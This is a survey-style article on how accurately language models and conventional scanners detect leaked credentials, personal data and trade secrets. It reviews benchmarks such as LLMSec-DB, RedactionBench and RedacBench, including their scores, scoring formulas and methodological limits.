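To measure what scanners miss, testers need to know about every credential in advance. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) therefore invented the credentials. Their benchmark, LLMSec-DB, has 300 short snippets, 200 sensitive and 100 benign, modelled on comments that researchers leave in the source files of their papers. They placed the snippets among real comments from 1,000 papers because models tend to do worse on long inputs. The result is a seeded corpus, a test collection that mixes invented sensitive items with ordinary files so that testers know the right answers. They used the benchmark to choose a model for an audit of 100,000 papers on the preprint archive arXiv.

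Each of the 25 models they tested had to sort what it found under six labels:

- credentials, which here include payment card details
- personal data
- network identifiers, such as usernames, IP addresses and machine names
- material from peer review
- disputes between co-authors
- other sensitive content

A snippet can need more than one label, so Dubniczky and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Exact-match accuracy gives a model credit only if its labels exactly match the correct ones, while at-least-one accuracy gives credit for a single correct label. In one of their examples, a line from a Windows log contains an account name, a password and a machine name, and should be labelled "credential" and "network identifier". A model that answers only "network identifier" fails by the first measure and passes by the second, even though it missed the password.

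Dubniczky and colleagues consider the at-least-one score more useful for their audit, because any correct label sends the snippet to a human reviewer, who will then see the password. That score would be a poor guide for a tool that cancels leaked passwords automatically. The ranking of models also depends on which score is used. GPT-5 had the best exact-match accuracy, at 82.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best at-least-one accuracy, at 93.3%, but an exact-match accuracy of only 75.0%.

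The scores for single labels are more informative. The table shows the median of each count across the 25 models.

| Label | Snippets with this label | Found (median) | False alarms (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Personal data | 44 | 44 | 17 |
| Network identifier | 40–42, depending on the model's row | 29 | 17 |

Thirteen models found all 50 credentials, and 19 found at least 48. The worst found 37. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 50 with no false alarms. Llama 4 Scout also found all 50, but nearly half of its credential alerts were false alarms (43 in total).

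Network identifiers were much harder to find, perhaps because a machine name can look like any other abbreviation, while people who write down a password usually say what it is for. The credential result rests on a small sample, so even a model that finds 50 out of 50 credentials could miss about one in twenty in the long run.

TruffleHog found four of the 50 credentials and raised many false alarms, but its results depend as much on the choice of test material as on the scanner itself. In SecretBench, it found 52% of the distinct secrets. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruffleHog found 94% in a collection of GitHub issues, the public messages in which users report software faults. TruffleHog could be expected to do well there, because the collection's builders chose its candidates with the same 761 regular expressions as SecretBench, and 751 of those came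 from TruffleHog's own code.

### Documents, tickets and chats

The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners. In 2025, 28% of the credential leaks GitGuardian recorded occurred entirely outside source code, in chat, task-tracking and note-keeping tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. People share passwords in these tools while fixing an urgent fault or helping a new colleague. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks found only in these tools as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

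*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for whole documents. Its main test used 1,000 invented documents, of which 150 contained credentials and 250 were safe.

| System | Credential documents found | Safe documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33.2% |
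| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 96.0% | 2.0% |
| 48 regular expressions | 84.0% | 12.8% |

The commercial models missed almost nothing, but their false alarms would be a serious problem in an ordinary company. Some of the safe documents were designed to cause false alarms, such as tutorials with placeholder keys, so the false alarm rates would probably be lower on everyday files. The false alarms also cover every kind of sensitive content in the test, not only credentials. All four commercial models have successors, which may raise fewer false alarms.

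The fine-tuned model's advantage also calls for caution, because Dobrovolskyi built both the model and the test, and trained the model partly on invented documents. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 answers from this test and a second one, and found that 15 of the model's 25 apparent errors were errors in the answer key. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little.

Tickets are messier than documents because they mix ordinary sentences with pasted logs and commands. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected 54,148 candidate strings from GitHub issues and judged 5,881 to be real secrets. Given a few examples, GPT-4o found 93% of the secrets in the test set, and 70% of its alerts were correct. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found about 94% of the secrets, and about 95% of its alerts were correct.

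The results were weaker on 1,489 issues from 178 repositories that the researchers had not used before. A fine-tuned model found 26 of the 30 secrets but raised 25 false alarms, so about half of its alerts were wrong. One reason is that secrets made up 2% of cases there instead of 11%.

Ahmed and colleagues also read 500 randomly chosen issues, including some that none of their regular expressions had flagged, and found no secrets that the expressions had missed. But if secrets were as rare in that sample as in the 178 repositories, it contained only about ten, too few to rule out that the expressions miss one in five. Issues on a public site may also differ from private messages, where people have less reason to be careful.

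None of these tests uses real workplace chats, which companies rarely share with researchers. There is a related gap for "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills can contain credentials in plain-language instructions, which existing detectors do not cover.

People aren't very good at finding credentials either. In the IssueGuard study, researchers told 50 developers, testers and managers to look for secrets in issue reports before submitting them. Without the tool's help, 66% still submitted a secret they had overlooked. A model that misses a few percent of secrets could therefore be a large improvement on asking employees to be careful.

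### Which credentials are still hard to find?

Private keys and API keys in a known format are now easy to find, often with just a good scanner. Models help most with passwords, as long as the surrounding text hints at what the string is for. GitHub explains in *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* that its scanner uses regular expressions for known formats and AI for passwords that follow no provider's format.

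Sample and default passwords are still hard to classify. Ahmed and colleagues describe a configuration file for Airflow, a program for scheduling tasks, in which the password is "airflow". The annotators labelled it a secret to be safe, while the model labelled it harmless. Either label could be right, because the password is a common placeholder but also works on any server whose owner never changed it.

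Models also miss credentials when they see only part of a document. Rahman and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model missed some long private keys because the text it received was too short, and doubling the input limit reduced the misses. Dobrovolskyi's test used only the first 6,000 characters of each document, so a system set up the same way would miss a password on page ten of a long manual. The tests consist almost entirely of text, so their results may not carry over to screenshots or photographs of handwritten notes.

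Scanners and models can both miss credentials in web code. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined the code that one organisation's web applications send to visitors' browsers and assembled a list of 194 credentials. The best scanner that only read the code found 36.6% of them, and the best one designed for running applications found 77.8%. Manual analysis found 27 credentials that all nine scanners missed. Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model than those in LLMSec-DB, also missed all 27.

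Claude had helped to compile the list, so its recall on the other 167 credentials means little, but it did miss 27. Those misses suggest that the near-perfect scores on short snippets don't extend to large, compressed files of program code. All the credentials came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud services, so the share of misses could be quite different elsewhere.

A high score on SecretBench, the GitHub issues or LLMSec-DB does not mean that a model can tell which credentials still work. People labelled the first two by judging how a string looks in context, and the credentials in LLMSec-DB are invented. Automatic checks against the systems themselves can't always show whether a credential works, because according to GitGuardian, 46% of leaked critical secrets are of kinds that have no validation checker.

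## How well do models recognise personal data?

Language models find more personal data than older tools do and are especially good at finding identity numbers and other data in a fixed format. They make more mistakes when sensitivity depends on the context. People disagree about many of those cases, so some of the apparent errors reflect disagreement over the right answer.

### Format and context

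A US social security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four, so a scanner can find one in any document unless someone has disguised it, for example by reversing or encoding the digits. Other data becomes sensitive because of what appears next to it. A stranger learns very little from the name "M. Keller" in the paint maker's visitor book, but the same name beside a diagnosis in the sick-leave sheet reveals information about her health, which is a special category of data under the GDPR.

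Al Zubaidi tested more than 24 models from six families and found that they recognised data by its format much more reliably than by its context. One model never leaked a credential but leaked patient identifiers in every test that used health information. Al Zubaidi counted both repeating sensitive data word for word and not noticing it at all as failures. Only the second is clearly a failure of recognition, since a model can recognise a secret and still repeat it.

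### Contextual integrity

Most researchers who test whether models take context into account start from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting, not simply on whether it stays secret. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

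Suppose Keller gives the paint maker's personnel office a doctor's note so that she can receive sick pay. Nobody would object to that, but the office would violate her privacy if it then forwarded the same note to the sales team. A model that sees only the note can't distinguish the two cases, so a tester who asks whether the note is sensitive should name the recipient. Otherwise, the model has to assume one.

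The theory is less helpful when people in the same setting disagree about the setting's norms. For example, some offices send round an email when a colleague is ill, and some people who work there hate this.

### Detect, then reflect

Telkamp and Hulsebos turned part of this theory into two procedures for tables. In one, called detect-then-reflect, the model first checks whether each column matches one of 27 types of personal data. Only matching columns go on to the reflection step, where the model is given five rows of the table and the types it found in other columns. It then rates the column as not sensitive, moderately sensitive (could identify someone in combination with other data) or highly sensitive (identifies someone on its own). The scores below count both moderately and highly sensitive columns as sensitive.

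| System | Precision, detection only | Recall, detection only | Precision after reflection | Recall after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 53% | 63% | – | – |
| Microsoft Presidio | 52% | 62% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 64% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 94% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 87% | 75% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 97% | 73% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to detect, GPT-4o-mini to reflect | – | – | 90% | 86% |

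Qwen3 14B's high recall comes from the detection step. Reflection lowers its recall slightly but also reduces false alarms. For every 100 truly sensitive columns, Qwen3 14B raised roughly 73 false alarms before reflection and 35 after. The benefit varies a lot between models. Qwen3 8B hardly changed, while Gemma 3 12B's precision improved but its recall fell by 13 points.

Telkamp and Hulsebos also tried skipping type detection and asking the models directly which columns in the full table were sensitive. Qwen3 14B's recall fell to 89%, and GPT-4o-mini's to 56%. Detecting types first seems to make a model consider columns it would otherwise overlook.

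Most models correctly recognised columns of general-purpose ID numbers but classed them as harmless. This mistake is understandable, since a staff number identifies someone only to a reader who has the staff list. These models made the opposite mistake with names, often flagging them where human labellers had not.

### Retrieve, then detect

The second procedure deals with sensitivity that depends on facts outside the table. Telkamp and Hulsebos tested it on humanitarian data. The system looks up the data-sharing rules for the country the table concerns, or uses a general template if that country has none. The model then reads these rules with the table's headings and five rows. It gives each column one of four sensitivity levels and cites the rule it applied. A table counts as sensitive if any column reaches the second level.

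The test used nine invented tables with sensitive content and 14 real, harmless tables that the researchers had picked because they were difficult. Without the rules, every model flagged all nine sensitive tables but also many harmless ones. With the rules, GPT-4o-mini still caught all nine, and its false alarms fell from about ten to four, which raised its precision from 47% to 69%. Qwen3 8B reached 78% precision but missed two sensitive tables. Gemma 3 12B did slightly worse with the rules than without them.

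Nine sensitive tables are too few to estimate recall reliably. A model that finds 72% of such tables on average would find all nine about one time in twenty. Because every sensitive table was invented and every harmless one was real, a model could also have scored well by noticing which tables looked artificial. The many false alarms suggest that the models didn't rely much on this.

Two humanitarian data experts read the models' explanations and judged them accurate and highly informative. This is encouraging for practical use because a reviewer can check a cited rule more easily than a bare label. However, someone must first write usable rules for the procedure.

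### RedactionBench

Offices also hold letters, forms and emails, which are harder to check because personal details can appear anywhere in a sentence. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 published models on redaction, which means hiding every sensitive character and leaving the rest readable. Its 200 documents cover 11 domains. Seven contain ordinary documents (academic, email, financial, government, legal, medical and operations), and the other four contain code, data files, system logs and records of typed commands.

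About half the documents are based on real ones, such as tax forms and hospital discharge summaries, and the others are synthetic. The researchers used language models to generate fictional personal details, then removed patterns that showed the details were fake, such as phone numbers containing 555 and identity numbers with digits in ascending order. They had noticed the same patterns in many other benchmarks.

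They marked some items as mandatory, meaning that they are unsafe to share in any setting, and others as contextual, meaning that the right choice depends on facts the document doesn't supply. Everything else should stay visible. The R-Score combines the three:

R-Score = mandatory coverage / (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-positive penalties)

Mandatory coverage adds up the share of each mandatory item that the model hid. A contextual item adds no penalty if the model hides all or none of it. If the model hides only part of it, the penalty is the share left visible. Hiding harmless text adds a penalty of 1 point for each stretch, or 2 if the model hides a whole gap of at least three characters between two marked items.

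Suppose a note from the paint maker contains two mandatory items, the password "Tulip-4471" and an eight-digit tax number, and one contextual item, the job title "controller". A model hides the whole password, six digits of the tax number, the first five letters of the job title and one harmless word in the middle of a sentence. Its score is

(1 + 0.75) / (2 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.50

If the model had masked none or all of "controller", the score would have been 1.75 / 3, or about 0.58. The length of an item makes no difference, so a long address doesn't outweigh a short password. The score also doesn't depend on how the model masks the text, so a row of asterisks counts the same whether or not it keeps the brackets and hyphens of a phone number.

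| System | Kind | All 200 documents | Ordinary documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Frontier model | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier model | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Large open-weight model | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model that labels each piece of text | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | Large open-weight model | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Gretel GLiNER | Named-entity tool | 0.47 | 0.54 |
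| OpenMed SuperClinical | Named-entity tool | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| B2NER 20B | Language model fine-tuned to find entities | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Named-entity tools are small programs that mark names, places, dates and similar items in text. They generally beat small language models built for the same job. On the *RedactionBench* leaderboard, those models scored between 0.10 and 0.40. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had an overall score close to that of Qwen3.5, even though it uses only 179 million parameters at a time and Qwen3.5 has 397 billion in total.

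The comparison between families is only approximate. Brynjólfsson and colleagues gave the large models file-editing tools because they had noticed this worked better than asking for the sensitive text. They also chose each GLiNER model's cut-off by its performance on the benchmark itself, which favours the GLiNER family.

Every system in the table did worse once code, logs and data files were included. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.44 on logs and GLM-5.1 only 0.08. Logs are full of addresses, identifiers and timestamps, and few come with a sentence explaining what they are. Claude had the best overall average but still scored 0.45 or less on a fifth of all documents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have successors, which may do better.

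The benchmark starts from contextual integrity, but its main score mostly doesn't test contextual judgment. A model can get a perfect score whether it hides every contextual item or none, except on documents with no mandatory items. This is fair, because the documents don't say who will receive them, but it makes a high R-Score only weak evidence that a model understands the setting. A high R-Score is stronger evidence that the model finds clearly sensitive items and marks their boundaries precisely.

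### Documents on their way to a chatbot

A DLP tool often needs only one decision per document, whether to allow it or block it. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026), a study for the security training organisation SANS, looks at files that employees upload to AI chatbots. Screening at upload is the company's last chance to keep a file inside its own environment. Davis argues that commercial DLP products are falling behind because they still detect most data with regular expressions or keywords, and investigates whether large and small language models can classify the uploads by context instead.

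Dobrovolskyi's fine-tuned model put 95.0% of 1,000 test documents in the right category. The categories cover security risks in general, so this score is not for personal data alone. The model runs on the company's own machines, so it can check files without sending them outside.

Correctly classifying a file as personal data is enough to stop an upload, but not to work out whom to notify after a breach. A model could correctly label a 40-page personnel file as personal data after recognising only one of the thirty employees in it.

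### Facts that the text never states

A reader can also infer personal facts that a text doesn't state. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", the price of karak (a spiced tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games opening ceremony after school. The post contains no name, address or date of birth for a scanner to find, but the place name points to Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is probably around 28 to 33 now.

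In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this ability in language models. They read 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and recorded what they could work out about each writer, rating how certain they were and how hard it had been. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain about and asked nine models to infer the same facts from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time.

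| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer was in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models made such inferences 240 times faster than human labellers and at a hundredth of the cost.

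A model's answer counts as correct if it matches the researchers' label, which they didn't check with the person who wrote the comment. The labels are probably good, because the labellers, unlike the models, could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases. A more serious limitation is that the test includes only facts that a person had managed to infer, so it can't measure how often a model confidently invents an age or income for someone who gave no clue to it.

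Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed the names, places, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the facts that had been easiest for people to find, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The smaller drop is weak evidence because it reflects a change from nine to eight correct answers out of 13. The overall finding that a model can still infer a lot after explicit details are deleted is much more secure.

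Later studies have made the task more demanding. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four models 50 tweets from each user and asked for the user's occupation and interests. Gemini did best throughout, and Llama did worst. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well with broad categories of occupation, but both got worse with finer ones. A model that can tell someone works in health care may therefore be much less reliable at telling whether she is a nurse or a pharmacist.

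Testers have also begun to let models decline to guess. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026), which proposes a defence against such inference, still uses a version of Staab and colleagues' setup that asks for three guesses every time, but *GraphProfiler* (2026) lets the model answer "Unknown" and tells it not to guess from stereotypes. This better tests the skill a data protection officer needs, because a model that guesses an engineer is a man will often be right even when the text reveals nothing about that engineer's sex.

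These tests measure how accurately a model can infer personal details from a text, but not whether it would flag the text as sensitive without being prompted. A model might infer from a batch of emails that an employee is pregnant, yet label the same emails "no personal data" when asked to look for names and numbers.

### How far do people agree?

Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to redact parts of the benchmark's ordinary documents. The participants hid 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text visible. Some participants hid nearly all contextual items and others hardly any, so they seem to have had different policies on privacy rather than all being unsure.

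Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The participants' overall alpha was 0.54, which is moderate at best.

Such disagreement limits how well any model can do when the answer key is one person's opinion. If a share p of people would hide an item, two people chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that gives everyone the same answer can match a random person with a probability of at most p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The average disagreement for each kind of item then sets an upper limit on the match:

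| Kind of item | Chance that two people disagree | Highest possible match with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 18.3% | about 90% |
| Contextual | 32.9% | about 79% |
| Harmless text | 10.2% | about 95% |

The limit for contextual items could be as low as 67%, depending on how the disagreement is spread among those items. A model that scored 95% against one person's contextual labels would most likely have learned that person's habits or seen the answers.

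Models can reach higher agreement with an answer key that averages many people's ratings, because individual differences partly cancel out. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) collected privacy ratings of 250 texts from 677 people and 13 models. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) used those ratings to test a small model trained to imitate a large one. The small model's agreement (alpha) was 0.737 with the average human rating and 0.514 with individual people's ratings. People had an average alpha of 0.54 with each other, so the small model agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed among themselves.

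In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), leading models also disagreed substantially with each other when judging whether an AI agent's responses respected privacy. Giving the models human annotations for the same task increased agreement between every pair and brought their judgments closer to the researchers' own labels. Some of that improvement may come from copying, because in one version of the test the annotations covered the same response the model was judging.

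This limit mostly doesn't apply to the R-Score, because it doesn't penalise either choice on contextual items. Brynjólfsson and colleagues see no level at which the typical participant stops agreeing with the answer key, so they expect a score near 1.0 to be possible on the documents people redacted. If they are right, most of the gap between the best models and a perfect score is model error. But the participants started with partly redacted text, and those redactions influenced what they did, so some may have just left a nearly finished page alone.

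On 48 of these documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the participants' most common decisions scored 0.77. The participants were not privacy experts, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than one. They lost points mainly by hiding too much and by marking boundaries imprecisely, which affects the score more than it affects a person's privacy.

A company can reduce the disagreement by writing down what it wants to protect. *RedacBench* (2026) applies this idea by giving the model a security policy with each text. Annotators then have to agree only on what the policy means, which is easier than agreeing on what privacy requires, but not always easy. If the paint maker bans health data outside the personnel office, the rule clearly covers Keller's doctor's note, but it is less clear whether it covers an email telling the sales team that she "will be off again until March".

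## Can models recognise trade secrets?

No published benchmark seems to test whether a model can pick out the trade secrets in a company's files. The closest benchmarks test whether a model can apply a written policy, spot classified material or withhold company data. Models do well on some of these, but none requires them to tell a trade secret from ordinary business information.

Trade secrets are harder to recognise than credentials or personal data. The text around a password or a diagnosis often shows what it is, but information is only a trade secret if people at other firms don't know it, and no document can show that. Trade secrets also have no typical form, and one may be a recipe, a customer list or a single temperature.

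### Testing one pricing formula

Suppose the paint maker's head of sales emails her three representatives a formula for quotes:

price per litre = 1.35 × resin cost per litre + €0.80

She tells them to take off 6% for any customer that also gets quotes from a certain rival, and ends with "Keep this within the team."

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Besides the basic tests of secrecy, reasonable measures and value, the Act requires that others can't easily find the information by lawful means. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the Act's wording, "not being readily ascertainable by proper means".

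*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists 26 more specific factors that legal experts drew from trade secret cases. Half favour the firm that claims the secret and half the defendant. Many concern how the defendant got the information, for example by bribery or deception, so they matter only once someone has taken it. The others help show what a model could learn from the email.

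| Question | What the email shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the law protect this kind of information? | Yes, it is a business formula | Nothing |
| Does it concern customers or suppliers? | Partly, which favours the defendant | How much weight a court would give this |
| Did the firm take reasonable measures? | The head of sales asked the team to keep it private | Who else can open the file, and whether the team signed confidentiality agreements |
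| Do competitors already know it? | Nothing | Whether a rival has hired a former representative, or whether most paint makers price this way |
| Could a rival work it out lawfully? | The formula is simple | How many quotes a rival can see |
| Does secrecy give it value? | A rival that knew it could probably underbid the firm | Whether the firm still uses it |

A rival might need only two quotes to work out the main formula. Suppose customers show it one for €3.50 a litre, from a month when resin cost €2.00, and another for €4.04, from a month when resin cost €2.40. If the rival guesses that the price is a multiple of the resin cost plus a fixed amount, it can calculate both:

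multiple = (4.04 − 3.50) / (2.40 − 2.00) = 1.35

fixed amount = 3.50 − 1.35 × 2.00 = 0.80

The 6% discount is harder to discover, because the rival would have to compare quotes to its own customers with quotes to everyone else. A model can easily do this algebra, but it can't tell from the email whether customers share quotes or have promised to keep them confidential.

A model with access to more files could settle more of these questions. Access settings and signed agreements, for example, show a good deal about how the firm protects its information. A web search could prove that the formula is public by finding a single page that contains it, but finding nothing wouldn't prove that competitors don't know it. Models can therefore rule out trade secrets more reliably than they can confirm them. That may be enough for a DLP tool, which can flag the email as a possible trade secret and leave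 the open questions to someone in the sales department.

### How broadly do companies claim secrecy?

A company's own opinion of what is secret can't safely be used to mark a model's answers, because companies have reasons to claim too much. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that US companies increasingly use trade secret claims to hide embarrassing information. In their examples, companies tried to block the release of worker-injury and diversity statistics they had given to government agencies. Another company sued a former employee for misusing trade secrets when he had only offered jobs to his old colleagues.

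Graves and Katyal think some of this information isn't a trade secret, because the law traditionally covers information that firms use to compete. They support this with striking cases, which are good evidence that companies overclaim but can't show how often.

Other scholars want trade secret law to cover more, particularly companies' large data collections. Chen cites Geoffrey Xiao, who argues for treating such data as trade secrets in the United States, and Cui Guobin, who argues that trade secret law can protect most of it in China. Chen takes a middle position, accepting protection for confidential business data and private collections but mostly opposing it for collections whose entries the public can look up one by one, because the gain in business efficiency wouldn't justify the drawbacks. The exception is a collection that only a limited number of users can consult.

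The two camps are partly talking about different information. Injury statistics embarrass a company without helping its competitors much, while Xiao and Cui are concerned with data that competitors would like to copy. The camps come closest to disagreeing directly about collections of ordinary facts, since Graves and Katyal also want courts to question claims that such a collection is secret as a whole. Both camps would probably accept the paint maker's formula as a trade secret, because it clearly matters to competitors.

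This dispute affects how researchers should write a test's answer key. If they took every "confidential" stamp as correct, they would reward a model for repeating companies' exaggerated claims. Researchers who followed Graves and Katyal would instead mark the injury statistics as "not a trade secret". But the statistics could still be sensitive, since publishing them would hurt the company's reputation. The answer key therefore needs separate entries for sensitivity and for trade secrets.

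### Tests based on trade secret cases

A benchmark built from real trade secrets would be hard to publish, because a trade secret stops being one once it appears in a public dataset. Dobrovolskyi uses invented documents to test several kinds of sensitive data, explaining that classified material is by definition unpublished and that companies don't release sensitive financial documents. In place of real trade secrets, researchers have used legal cases, emails from a defunct company, and leaked diplomatic cables.

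Zhang and Ashley's study is the closest to the legal concepts. They used a language model to write thousands of short passages, each expressing one of the 26 factors. In one passage, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. They also included 901 passages that expressed none. They ran the passages through three small open-weight models and trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' internal activity.

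The classifiers ranked passages with a given factor above the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words also scored almost perfectly, so the models may have picked up little more than the wording. The passages also spell out facts that a company's own files leave out, such as the fact that competitors don't know the prices on a price list.

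Real court decisions have the same drawback, because by the time a court writes its decision, witnesses have supplied much of what the original files lacked. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 trade secret cases in which legal experts labelled factors such as whether the owner took security measures.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models weigh the facts of a trade secret case when they are given those facts. It used 253 pairs of invented cases, each presented as a list of four factors and a diagram of how the factors bear on broader legal issues. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were good at listing the differences between two cases. The hardest task was to find every difference that one side could stress and the other couldn't explain away,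 and only 11% to 34% of the models' answers were completely right.

The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong. The correct answers also came from formal rules that simplify how lawyers argue, and all the models date from 2025. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a current model would advise a company. They do suggest that a model that can spot relevant facts may not be able to weigh them.

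### Company emails and written policies

*RedacBench* tests models on 514 texts, including 342 real business emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The rest are 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and 36 student essays. The researchers and a language model broke the texts down into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer. In one email, an Enron employee looks for financing for a 134-unit apartment complex, and the facts include the complex's location and the month the land purchase should close.

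They also wrote 187 security policies and marked which facts each one protects. The model receives a text and a policy, and has to remove the protected facts while keeping the rest. The simplest method is masking, where the model blanks out words and phrases. The other is to rewrite the text once or several times. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether a reader could still infer each fact.

The table compares how many protected facts and how many harmless ones the models removed.

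| Model and method | Protected facts removed | Harmless facts removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 62.4% | 18.5 |
| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77.1% | 54.4% | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, two rewrites | 61.7% | 45.4% | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 31.4% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, masking | 51.6% | 27.2% | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, masking | 44.6% | 21.7% | 22.9 |

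GPT-5-mini removed more protected facts than any other model, but it also deleted most of the harmless ones. A model that deleted facts at random would, on average, remove the same percentage of each kind. For all eleven models and all three methods in the main results, the percentage of protected facts removed was 16 to 28 points higher than the percentage of harmless facts removed, so the models differed more in how much they deleted than in how well they chose what to delete.

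This understates how well the models recognised protected facts. A harmless fact may share a sentence with a protected one or let a reader infer it, so a careful model might delete both. A model may also recognise a protected fact and then fail to hide it well enough.

*RedacBench* is mainly a test of applying rules, because the policy tells the model what to protect. Some policies leave room for judgment. One covers "all sensitive information related to internal strategies, governance, future plans, and market insights", so the model has to decide what is sensitive. But the researchers wrote the policies to fit facts they had already found in the texts, and few companies have policies that match their files so closely. The scores also combine results for company emails, government emails and essays.

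### Confidential documents and diplomatic cables

TorchSight, Dobrovolskyi's system built around a fine-tuned Qwen model, sorts documents into seven categories, including "confidential". Its main test includes 100 invented documents in that category.

| System | Confidential documents labelled correctly | All 1,000 documents labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TorchSight's fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 95.0% |
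| GPT-5 | 100% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61% | 79.9% |
| 48 regular expressions | 0% | 52.7% |

These scores don't measure how well models recognise trade secrets, because the category consists largely of military and intelligence material, such as operation orders and documents marked "TOP SECRET", and has no subtype for trade secrets. Claude Opus 4 scored 61%, but it didn't necessarily consider the other 39 documents harmless. Each document gets one label, for its most serious content, so the model may have chosen a different sensitive category.

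GPT-5 made up some labels, including "mnpi", short for material non-public information, which could move a company's share price. This is a small sign that a model can notice a business secret without being given a category for it.

A stamp such as "TOP SECRET" can make a test far too easy. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Officials had classified each cable when they wrote it. The researchers collected 16,000 of these cables in a corpus called Strategic 16K. They counted 8,387 as sensitive because the classification restricted access, and the other 7,613 as not sensitive.

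The text of many cables reveals their classification. Zainab and colleagues removed codes such as "(S)" at the start of paragraphs, phrases stating the classification, and standard distribution notices. A simple classifier based on word counts was right 99.0% of the time on the raw cables but 86.3% on the cleaned corpus. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two sets of cables, but the classifier's near-perfect score on the raw cables probably depended mostly on the markings.

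The best of the six models, BERT, had 89.1% accuracy on the cleaned corpus. It found 86.7% of the sensitive cables, and 92.2% of the cables it flagged were sensitive. BERT is an early language model that researchers train to label text, and none of the six was a modern general-purpose model. BERT beat the word-count classifier by only about three percentage points, which suggests that these models rely mostly on vocabulary and subject matter. Those cues would help less with trade secrets, because a secret formula and a textbook formula use the same vocabulary.

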